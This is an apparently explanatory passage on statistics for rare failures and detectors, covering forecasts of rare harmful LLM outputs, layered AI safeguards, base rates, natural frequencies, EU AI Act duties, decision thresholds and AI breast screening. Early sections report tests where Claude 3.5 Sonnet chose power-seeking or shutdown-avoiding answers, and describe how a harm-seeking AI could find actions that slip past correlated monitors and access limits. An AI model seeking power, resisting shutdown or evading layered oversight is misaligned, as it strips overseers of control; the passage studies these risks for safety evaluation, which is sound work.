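If the developer sent each of the first 1,000 prompts once, none would be likely to produce a harmful answer. But according to the forecast, the worst of 100,000 prompts would produce one if someone sent it a few dozen times.

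To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking for instructions. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared the forecasts with the results for 10,000 to 90,000. In most experiments they used the probability that the tested model assigned to one particular harmful sentence, because sampling full answers would have been expensive.

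The forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. Forecasts of misuse that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 were that close 86 percent of the time. The average error across all test sizes was still a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the extremes, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method. Underestimates are more serious here because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

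The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when a model answers up to 500,000 prompts once each. With 1,000 test prompts, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The overall chance could be high even when no single prompt was likely to produce a harmful output, because many small risks added up.

Two further experiments came closer to ordinary use. In the first, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term for the substance. They forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75 percent of cases. In the second, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and measured how often it chose answers that sought power or avoided shutdown. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage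 points on average, and by 14 on questions where none of the tested instructions had made the model favour the unwanted answer. The questions were multiple-choice and written by a model, so the results may not apply to agents with real tools.

The method can't replace the 30,000 trials, but it can reveal a problem that 1,000 trials without a failure would miss. Its forecasts are too rough to show that a model meets a particular standard, since an error by a factor of 50 could mean 100 harmful answers where the forecast was two. Like the rule of three, it assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts and that attackers will not adapt. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while a popular model may receive a million times as many queries as its developer tested.

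### When a single failure would be catastrophic

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued since at least 2016 that no failure rate above zero is low enough for a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people. Ordinary computer security tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, and a bank that loses some money can recover. He argues that one failure of a superintelligent system could be catastrophic and irreversible, so its safeguards would have to work every time, which no security system has ever done.

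If each action carries a risk p of catastrophe, the risk over N independent actions is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or about p × N when the result is small. Keeping the total risk below 1 in 1,000 over a billion actions therefore requires a p below 1 in a trillion. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take 3 trillion trials without a catastrophe, and each trial would risk causing one, so testing alone can't establish such a figure.

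Engineers in other fields rely on designs in which several things must go wrong before anyone is hurt. Aviation regulators expect an aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show that a system meets this standard, manufacturers measure how often each component fails and calculate how often the backups would fail as well, rather than flying 3 billion hours.

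The same reasoning applies to layers of safeguards around an AI. Suppose a harmful action has to get past the model's training, then a monitoring program, then a limit on what the agent can access, and each layer misses 1 in 100. If the layers fail independently, only 1 harmful action in a million gets past all three. Independence also makes the evidence more practical to gather. About 300 trials without a failure would support a failure rate of 1 in 100 for one layer, so all three layers would need about 900, while testing the combined system to 1 in a million would take about 3 million.

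The weak point is again the assumption that the layers fail independently. If 1 harmful action in 1,000 can get past all three layers for the same reason, the combined failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, and better performance on the other 999 will hardly improve it. A monitor built from the same model might share its blind spots. An AI that was trying to cause harm could also look for actions that all the layers miss, as a human attacker would. The 900 trials would not reveal a shared weakness, because each trial tests only one layer.

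Yampolskiy's conclusion also depends on how long the risk lasts. A constant 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year adds up to 63 percent over a century and approaches certainty after that. If the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2 percent. A failure rate above zero therefore doesn't make catastrophe inevitable, provided that safeguards improve faster than the danger grows. That condition is hard to meet for a system that becomes more capable every year, and a record without catastrophes can't show that developers are meeting it. By the rule of three, even 30 years without a catastrophe would be compatible with a risk of nearly 10 percent a year.

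## Which ways of presenting the figures help people judge them?

People interpret test results better from counts of cases than from percentages. On average, about a quarter of people can work out what a positive result means from counts, compared with 4 percent from percentages. Since most people get it wrong even with counts, a performance report should state the probability that a positive result is correct. Explaining an AI's accuracy more clearly does not necessarily lead people to make better decisions with it.

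### The same detector in percentages and in counts

Suppose a bank uses the million-case detector, with 80 percent sensitivity, to look for fraudulent card payments. It could describe the detector to its staff in percentages:

> 0.01 percent of payments are fraudulent. If a payment is fraudulent, there is an 80 percent chance that the detector will flag it. If a payment is legitimate, there is a 1 percent chance that the detector will flag it. How likely is a flagged payment to be fraudulent?

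Or it could use counts:

> Out of 1,000,000 payments, 100 are fraudulent. The detector flags 80 of these 100. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate payments. How many of the flagged payments are fraudulent?

Psychologists call the second kind of figures natural frequencies because they are the counts a person would get by tallying the payments as they came in. Both descriptions give the same answer, but the counts require much less calculation.

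| Step | From percentages | From counts |
|---|---|---|
| Find the share of legitimate payments | 1 − 0.0001 = 0.9999 | not needed |
| Find the correct flags | 0.0001 × 0.80 = 0.00008 | 80, already given |
| Find the false flags | 0.9999 × 0.01 = 0.009999 | 9,999, already given |
| Add them | 0.010079 | 10,079 |
| Divide | 0.00008 ÷ 0.010079 = 0.8% | 80 ÷ 10,079 = 0.8% |

Whoever prepared the counts has already done the subtraction and both multiplications, so the reader doesn't have to. The reader can also ignore the base rate, because the counts already reflect it. There are only 80 correct flags because only 100 payments are fraudulent.

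This works only if all the counts come from the same million payments. If a bank instead wrote that the detector flags 80 of every 100 fraudulent payments and 1 of every 100 legitimate ones, it would just be restating percentages, and the reader would still have to allow for how rare fraud is.

### How many people get the right answer

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems of this kind, including one about HIV tests with the same base rate as the fraud example. Each student attempted every problem twice, once with percentages and once with counts, in sessions a week apart, and wrote down the working. An answer counted only if both the number and the method were right. The students solved 16 percent of the problems with percentages and 46 percent with counts. The most common wrong method was to work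 out the share of all cases that are both real and flagged, and then stop without doing the division, an error that Shavit's model allows for.

Doctors did about as well as the students. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that doctors gave the right answer 46 percent of the time when the figures were given as counts.

Later studies confirmed the advantage of counts but mostly found lower scores. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, combined 90 comparisons from 30 papers. The table below shows the averages from the version of this analysis published in 2017, which Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) give in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*. It also includes results for students in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* (2023), people who read about prenatal tests in *Improving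 patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* (2023), and UK adults in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024).

| People tested | Right with percentages | Right with counts |
|---|---|---|
| Students in Salzburg, 1995 | 16% | 46% |
| Average of earlier studies, 2017 | 4% | 24% |
| Students, 2023 | 36% | 68% |
| Readers of prenatal test results, 2023 | almost none | almost 30% |
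| UK adults, usual wording, 2024 | 0.5–3% | 1–4% |

*The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences* (2024) reports that only 14 to 17 percent of people in three online studies answered correctly when the figures were given as counts, and argues that researchers have often overestimated how much counts help the general public. The highest scores come from students. Counts also seem to help most the people who are already comfortable with numbers, as Chapman and Liu (2009) found among 342 college students in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*.

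#### Why counts often fail

Many people don't use the counts they are given. Weber and colleagues gave 180 students, most of them training to teach mathematics, two problems, one with percentages and one with counts. About half the students turned the counts into percentages before calculating, and only 9 percent of their answers were right, compared with 61 percent among students who kept the counts. The students chose their own methods, so the better mathematicians may have picked the easier one. Weber and colleagues point out that German schools mostly teach these problems with probabilities, which may lead students to think that counts are not proper mathematics.

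Wording matters too. In seven experiments with 4,909 people, Sirota and colleagues found that the usual problems often leave it unclear which group a number refers to. One standard version describes a prenatal test that is positive for "12 of every 15 such women". The clearer version names the group each time and introduces the false positives with "In addition to those 12 women", a cue to add the two numbers. With clearer wording, between 10 and 28 percent of people got the answer exactly right, compared with 87 percent when the same calculation was set as plain arithmetic. Most people can therefore do the calculation but can't tell from the description what to calculate.

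Sirock, Vogel and Seufert (2026) found that people learned to solve such problems better from a two-by-two table, like the confusion matrix for the million cases, than from the formula. A square divided into areas sized to match the numbers worked about as well as the table. In *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*, one hour of training raised the share of students who could solve the percentage version from 36 to 64 percent.

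#### When a second test follows

Counts for one test are awkward if a second test follows, because they don't show how the second test will sort the cases the first one flagged. The reader has to turn the counts back into rates and apply those rates to the flagged cases. With odds, the reader can multiply by the likelihood ratio again. If 10 people in 1,000 have a virus, the odds are 10 to 990. A positive result on a test with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises them to 80 to 990, and a second, independent positive result raises them to 640 to 990.

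Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, compared the two formats in a randomised trial with 329 medical and psychology students:

| | Right with counts | Right with odds and likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|
| After one positive test | 36% | 22% |
| After two positive tests | 5% | 11% |

Odds doubled the success rate for two tests, but nearly nine in ten students still failed. Students also rated the same test as more accurate when they saw odds, perhaps because the phrase "increases eightfold" sounds impressive, although they found odds harder to understand. The way a report presents a test can change both how good the test seems and whether people interpret the result correctly.

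People's opinions are a poor guide to which format works. In the prenatal study, people rated percentages and counts as equally useful, even though almost nobody got the right answer from percentages.

### Analogies and labels for AI

Switching from "80% correct" to "20% wrong" has had uncertain effects on how people use an AI, so researchers have tried explaining the figure instead. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) asked 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications. They first decided on their own, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their minds. The AI was right on seven of the ten.

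| What people saw | Final decisions that were right |
|---|---|
| The recommendation only | 54% |
| The recommendation and "75% accurate" | 55% |
| The same, with an analogy | 48% |

The analogies compared the AI's reliability with that of a five-day weather forecast or a Covid vaccine, or with the punctuality of French trains. Neither the accuracy figure nor the analogies significantly changed how much people trusted the AI or how often they followed it. People who saw an analogy made worse decisions. On average, all three groups would have done better if they had accepted every recommendation.

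People who knew more about the subject of their analogy felt they understood the system better, but He and colleagues didn't test whether they actually did. The researchers suspect that people overrated their skill at judging loans, and that the analogies reminded them that the AI could be wrong. In a second study, 248 people saw all three analogies, and it made no difference which one they were using. An analogy, like the accuracy figure, doesn't show which recommendations are wrong.

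Labels can carry more information than a single figure. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 US patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that uses AI to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The patients compared pairs of labels and chose the device they would trust more. Each item raised the chance that they would choose a device by the following amount:

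| Item on the label | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Approval by a regulator | 19 points |
| High performance instead of low | 17 points |
| A health professional checks the results | 16 points |
| Benefit compared with usual care | 14 points |
| Data sharing only if the patient opts in | 9 points |
| Endorsement by medical experts | 7 points |
| External testing instead of internal | 3 points |
| Proactive safety checks instead of reactive ones | none |

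The same items, apart from the safety checks, also made patients more willing to use the device, but nobody made a real medical decision. In a second experiment, patients called the labels easy to understand in 84 percent of their ratings. Zhu and colleagues took this as a sign of good comprehension but didn't ask the patients to interpret an alert.

The labels would not have helped much with that. They gave how often the app is right for wearers who have the condition and for wearers who don't. None of the items gave the share of alerts that are right. If both rates were 95 percent and 1 wearer in 100 had the condition, only about 16 percent of alerts would be right.

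Patients also gave little weight to external testing, in which a device is tested on people outside the group its developers used, although this is some of the best evidence that the performance figures will hold for other patients. Higher performance raised trust by 22 points among patients who were good at reading health information and by 11 points among the others, so, as with natural frequencies, the people who most needed help got less from the figures.

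### A model performance statement

A bank employee who sees a flag needs to know how many of the bank's flags are right and how many frauds the detector misses. Most people can't work this out even from well-presented figures, so the report should give the answers directly. It should also put counts beside the percentages, give an interval for each error rate, and describe the payments the bank tested the detector on.

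For the detector with 80 percent sensitivity, a statement could read as follows. The test results are invented.

> About 100 of every 1,000,000 card payments at this bank are fraudulent. Out of 1,000,000 payments, we expect the detector to flag about 10,080, of which about 80 will be fraudulent (0.8 percent, or 1 in 126) and about 10,000 will be legitimate. A flag is a reason to check a payment, but it does not show that the customer has done anything wrong. The detector will miss about 20 of the 100 fraudulent payments. A payment it does not flag has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being fraudulent, compared with 1 in 10,000 before the check. Between March and May 2026, we tested the detector, at the threshold now in operation, on 500 known frauds and 100,000 legitimate payments by personal customers in the UK. It flagged 400 of the frauds (80 percent, 95 percent interval 76 to 83 percent)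 and 1,000 of the legitimate payments (1 percent, 95 percent interval 0.94 to 1.06 percent). We have not tested it on business accounts or on payments made abroad. The share of flagged payments that are fraudulent depends on how common fraud is. It would be about 7 percent if 1 payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, and about 45 percent if 1 in 100 were.

The statement leaves out the detector's overall accuracy of 98.998 percent because a detector that never flagged anything would score higher, at 99.99 percent. If a bank feels obliged to publish the accuracy, it should put the 99.99 percent figure next to it.

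The intervals cover only random sampling variation in the test. Together, they put the share of flags that are correct between roughly 0.7 and 0.9 percent. A tenfold rise in fraud would increase that share about ninefold, so the base rate is the figure to update most often. It is also hard to measure, because undetected frauds are missing from both the base rate and the test.

Other detectors would need different details. A detector of AI-written essays should come with separate false alarm counts for students writing in a second language. It should also come with results for several base rates, because schools don't know how many of their students use AI. If a test produced no errors, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the error rate to print instead of "0 percent".

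### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to state "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and face recognition. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the accuracy users can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must describe how the system performs for particular groups of people.

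These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys. They probably won't apply to the bank's detector, because the Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

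A maker could follow the wording of both articles and still mislead its customers, because neither specifies which metrics are relevant or mentions the share of flags that are right. Suppose a face recognition system had the same error rates as the bank's detector, and 1 passer-by in 10,000 were on the watchlist. Its maker could truthfully declare an accuracy of 98.998 percent, a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. A police force could easily conclude that about 99 percent of alerts would be right, when the real share would be 0.8 percent.

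A regulator would have grounds to object. Article 13 also requires the information to be clear and comprehensible to the organisation using the system and, where applicable, to help it interpret the output. A low base rate is arguably a foreseeable circumstance that affects the alerts' accuracy. No court has decided what makers must do to comply, because the duties don't apply yet. A maker can't know every customer's base rate, but it could easily supply a table of results for several. Even then, the instructions would go to the police force, and neither article requires anyone to show them to the person the system flags.

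## When is a detector whose alarms are mostly false still worth using?

A detector is worth using if acting on its alarms does more good than harm. This can be true even when 19 of every 20 alarms are false. Most people would leave the house for 19 false fire alarms to escape one real fire, but hardly anyone would accept 19 wrongful arrests for each rightful one.

### The rule for acting

Suppose an alarm has a probability p of being real. Acting on a real case brings a benefit B compared with doing nothing, and acting on a false alarm does harm H. Acting is worthwhile on average if the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm:

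p × B > (1 − p) × H

Rearranging this gives the lowest probability at which to act:

act if p > H ÷ (H + B)

*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same rule for medical treatment and notes that the ratio of harm to benefit is usually subjective, so it varies between doctors and between patients. The 10 percent threshold for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, assumes the benefit is nine times the harm.

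If we know nothing about an alarm except that the detector raised it, p is the detector's precision. The table applies the rule to two detectors, each with a precision of 5 percent. The harms and benefits are invented, and only their ratio matters.

| | Leaving the house for a smoke alarm | Arresting a flagged person |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of acting on a false alarm | 1 | 9 |
| Benefit of acting on a real one | 1,000 | 1 |
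| Probability needed | 0.1% | 90% |
| Result of acting on 100 alarms, 5 of them real | 5 × 1,000 − 95 × 1 = +4,905 | 5 × 1 − 95 × 9 = −850 |

A precision of 5 percent is about 50 times the minimum that makes the smoke alarm worth using, but far too low to justify the arrest. Even if a wrongful arrest did only as much harm as a rightful one did good, the minimum would be 50 percent.

An alarm that is probably false can still justify a milder response. Police who get a face recognition alert usually start by asking who the person is. That does much less harm than an arrest, and the answer raises or lowers the probability that the match is correct before police have to decide whether to arrest the person.

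The rule weighs harm against benefit as if both fell on the same person. With a smoke alarm they do, since the household that puts up with the false alarms is also the one that escapes the fire. If a false alarm leads to an arrest, an innocent person bears the harm while other people get the benefit, which is a reason to set the threshold higher than the rule does.

### Comparing a detector with having none

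To judge a whole detector, we have to compare it with the two policies that don't need one, which are acting on every case and acting on none. Vickers and Elkin introduced a measure for this in 2006, called net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × H ÷ B) ÷ all cases

Net benefit counts the real cases found and subtracts the false alarms, each weighted by H ÷ B, the harm of a false alarm divided by the benefit of finding a real case. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the idea to C. S. Peirce, who also proposed a score for Finley's tornado forecasts. Finley forecast tornadoes 100 times and was right 28 times. Acting on those forecasts would have been better than ignoring them if the benefit of preparing for a real tornado was more than about 2.6 times the harm of preparing needlessly.

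Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use an invented study of men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer. Ten in every 100 have the dangerous, high-grade kind. A biopsy can find it, but is painful and can cause sepsis. A second test flags 4 of those 10 men and 9 of the other 90, so 69 percent of its flags are false. From these figures we can work out the net benefit per 100 men:

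| Lowest risk that justifies a biopsy | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy the men the test flags | Biopsy nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 20% | −12.5 | 1.8 | 0 |

A doctor willing to do up to 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a threshold of 10 percent and does best by using the test. A doctor willing to do up to 20 should skip the test and biopsy everyone, because the test misses six of the ten cancers.

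A detector that only flags or clears cases is better than acting on every case or on none if the threshold for action lies between the chance that a cleared case is real and the chance that a flagged case is real. With a lower threshold, every case would need action, including the cleared ones, and with a higher one, none would. For the prostate test, the range is 7 to 31 percent.

With the bank's fraud detector, which has 80 percent sensitivity, about 0.8 percent of flagged payments are fraudulent, compared with 0.002 percent of unflagged ones. Suppose checking a payment costs £2 and stopping a fraud saves £500. Checking is then worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above £2/£500, or 0.4 percent, which is true of flagged payments but not unflagged ones. Checking the 10,079 flagged payments in a million would cost about £20,200 and save £40,000. Checking all million would cost £2 million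 and save £50,000. The detector therefore gains the bank about £19,800, before running costs, even though more than 99 percent of its flags are false.

### AI in breast screening

MASAI, a trial in southwest Sweden, tested AI in breast cancer screening, where most alarms are false with or without AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, the AI system Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious spots on the higher-scoring images. Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for further tests.

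*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years.

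| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Share of recalls that found cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

About 70 percent of recalls in the AI group were false alarms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* lists anxiety and unnecessary, invasive procedures among the harms these can cause. There were 2.3 false alarms for each cancer found, so the recalls were worthwhile if finding a cancer does more than 2.3 times as much good as a needless recall does harm. Judged by accuracy alone, the screening would seem not worth doing, because telling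 every woman in the AI group that she was healthy would have been right about 99.2 percent of the time, compared with 98.4 percent for the screening.

The AI group had 76 more detected cancers than the standard-reading group and only seven more false alarms. The false alarm figure is uncertain, since the results are compatible with a range from 9 percent fewer to 11 percent more. But even an 11 percent increase would mean about 84 extra false alarms, roughly one for each extra cancer detected.

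The AI's own flags were much less precise than the recalls. It gave 3,800 women the top score, and at most 338 of them, or 9 percent, had cancer detected at screening. Recalling all 3,800 would have caused roughly 3,400 false alarms instead of 772. But a top score led only to a second reading, which takes some of a radiologist's time and does the woman no harm. Radiologists then dismissed most of the flags. They recalled 39 percent of the women whose mammograms the AI marked as extra-high risk (about 1.2 percent of all mammograms), although they had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false.

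Readings fell by 44 percent because more than nine in ten mammograms scored below 10 and needed one radiologist instead of two.

#### Cancers missed between screenings

The trial mainly tested whether the AI group would have many more interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reports that AI-assisted screening "achieved a 12% reduction" in them. The rate was 12 percent lower, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The result rules out an increase of more than 20 percent, the limit the researchers set in advance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, also describes the reduction as non-significant, though it calls the trial a milestone.

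The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret, because the calculation counts every cancer found as worth finding. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Chance may explain part of the gap of 65. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, in which case the AI helped doctors find them earlier. Others might have been cases of overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have caused any harm, and treating those women would have harmed them without any benefit.

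Hernström and colleagues found some evidence that the extra cancers mattered. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group had no more of the lowest-grade early growths, which are the most likely to be harmless, than the control group. Neither set of results covers deaths from breast cancer. The trial also used only one AI product and one make of mammography machine, in a country where radiologists recall relatively few women.

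### The dispute over a full-body scanner

Mammography was shown to reduce deaths from breast cancer before anyone added AI to it. Nobody has shown a similar benefit from whole-body scans of healthy people. In June 2026 Midjourney, a company known for generating images from text, announced a scanner that surrounds a person in a tank of water with ultrasound sensors. The company wants healthy people to have regular scans at spas and watch how their bodies change. The first spa is due to open in 2027.

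The announcement started an online argument between technology enthusiasts and doctors. *All Data Is Good Data* (Recht, 2026) describes the enthusiasts as believing that more information can only improve decisions. Recht, a computer scientist, finds the doctors' objections compelling. One objection is that the base rate is low. Recht illustrates this with the same numbers as the Harvard question, which mean that only about 2 percent of positive scans would be right.

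Existing scans have a similar problem. Geiger's *Everyone Has Something* reports that whole-body MRI finds something abnormal in 80 to 97 percent of healthy people. In one review of more than 6,000 screening scans, about 1 percent of the findings were cancer. These false positives are unusual because the lump is usually real but doesn't matter.

#### Testing the doctors' argument

A detector can be worth using even if only 2 percent of its alarms are real, just as a smoke alarm can be useful with a lower precision than that. At 2 percent, there are 49 false alarms for every real case, so following up every positive scan would be worthwhile if finding a real case did more than 49 times as much good as a needless follow-up did harm. A repeat scan might do little enough harm to meet that condition when a biopsy would not.

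The doctors' stronger argument is about the benefit of early detection. Recht notes that it has improved the chances of a cure much less than cancer researchers hoped in the 1950s, because some cancers are untreatable however early doctors find them and others are treatable even late. Under the rule for acting, a treatment that helps less has a higher threshold. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that is meant to prevent heart attacks but causes an equally bad side effect in 1 percent of the people who take it. If it prevents 10 percent of heart attacks, it is worth taking only for people whose risk is above 10 percent. If it prevents 20 percent, the threshold falls to 5 percent. If it prevented none, B would be zero and the threshold 100 percent, so even a perfect prediction would be no reason to take it.

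*Preliminary Thoughts On The Midjourney Scanner*, a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, quotes a radiologist, Dr Harris, on cancer scans. Harris says that the value of earlier detection is a hypothesis to be tested for each type of cancer, and that finding a cancer earlier can make things worse.

#### Testing the enthusiasts' argument

The enthusiasts' claim is correct for someone who reasons perfectly. They can ignore a result that isn't worth acting on, so a free scan can't leave them worse off on average.

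Suppose 100 people each have a lump and one of the lumps is cancer. If a needless biopsy does 1 unit of harm and catching the cancer does 19 units of good, a biopsy does more good than harm on average only when the chance of cancer is above 5 percent. A doctor who knows that each lump has a 1 percent chance of being cancer will biopsy nobody, so the scans do no harm. A doctor who thinks the chance is 50 percent will biopsy all 100 people, for a net result of 19 − 99 = −80 units, which leaves the patients worse off as a group than if they had not been scanned. Large errors of this kind are realistic, as the survey by Morgan and colleagues showed for positive mammograms.

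*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) proves a general version of this. It considers people who distort the correct Bayesian answer in some consistent way. If better information never leaves such a person worse off, and always improves some decision they could face, then they must be following Bayes' rule exactly, with no distortion. For everyone else, whether more information helps depends on the decision and on the mistakes they make.

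Doctors could perhaps limit the damage by acting only on the most alarming findings. Alexander has long wondered why this wouldn't work and has found no fully satisfying answer. One difficulty is that a patient who hears about a large mass in their brain is unlikely to ignore it, and a doctor who advises ignoring it may worry about a lawsuit. Another is that most serious problems cause symptoms before they look that bad on a scan, so a very high threshold might leave little for the scan to find.

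Comparing scans over several years may not help much either, because harmless growths also appear and get bigger. Alexander compares them to pimples, which would look worrying if we could see our skin only through a scanner.

For now the doctors have the better case, because studies of whole-body MRI screening have not found a benefit and ultrasound, which can't easily get through bone or air, shows less. That could change if an AI learned to tell dangerous growths from harmless ones, and Alexander thinks collecting the scans to train one may be the best argument for the project. A randomised trial could then test whether the people scanned lived longer or only had more biopsies.

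### What rare events do to the people who check

The calculations so far assume that people check alarms properly. When real cases are rare, people may start ignoring alarms because so many have been false, or they may look at a real case and fail to recognise it.

Security analysts call the first problem alert fatigue. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, studied a small part of it, the effect of a single false alarm on trust. They asked 364 people to play military operators or social media moderators while an AI classified 14 images. Most participants saw one false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point, and the rest saw none. Average trust was 2.72 on a five-point scale when a serious false alarm came last and 3.35 when a minor one did. In pairwise comparisons, the differences were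 significant only in the military setting.

The most recent mistake can evidently matter a lot. But one false alarm in 14 images is very different from 19 false alarms in every 20 alarms, and participants rated their trust without having to decide whether to ignore an alert. Ignoring an alert is also the right decision if the chance that it is real is below the threshold for checking it.

The second problem is the prevalence effect. People miss a larger share of real cases when those cases are rare, and researchers have observed this in radiology and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10 percent of the images showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51 percent of those images on average. A majority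 vote of seven students missed even more, because voting discards the correct answers when most voters are wrong.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Users got feedback on a third of the images, for which the platform already had the right answers. The researchers set the share of feedback images showing cancerous cells at 20 percent for some users and 50 percent for others. The share among the remaining images was 20 percent for everyone. The researchers also asked about half of the users to give a probability for each image instead of a yes-or-no answer.

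With 20 percent, users missed roughly 35 to 40 percent of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10 to 15 percent of the others. With 50 percent, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, although the images that needed labels were just as likely to be cancerous as before. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad each mistake is. If both were equally bad, it would be sensible to demand stronger evidence for something rare. But missing a cancer is usually worse than a false alarm, so demanding stronger evidence does harm here.

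Asking for probabilities and correcting them afterwards worked better still. Epping and colleagues adjusted each person's figures, averaged them across nine people for each image, and found that the averages were too low. In one set of labels, about three-quarters of the images with averages between 29 and 43 percent were cancerous. They used the feedback images to rescale the averages. In the group with 20 percent feedback, the crowd then missed about 9 percent of cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the others. Crowds giving yes-or-no answers had missed 28 percent, and an AI trained on their labels missed 24 percent, so most of the human bias carried over to the detector.

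When a detector's precision is low, the people who check its flags are also looking for something rare. If the bank's staff missed 40 percent of the frauds among the payments they checked, they would stop 48 frauds instead of 80, and the detector's gain would fall from about £19,800 to £3,800. If they missed half, the bank would do slightly better with no detector at all. A miss rate that high is plausible because only 0.8 percent of the flagged payments are fraudulent, far below the 20 percent in the labelling experiment.

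The bank could mix known frauds into the queue and tell staff when they miss one, much as DiagnosUs does with its feedback images. The MASAI trial used the detector to change what people expected. Radiologists could see each mammogram's risk score, partly so that they would be more alert where cancer was more likely and raise fewer false alarms where it was less likely. We can't tell from the trial how much the scores contributed to the extra cancers found, because the same radiologists also saw the spots the AI had marked.
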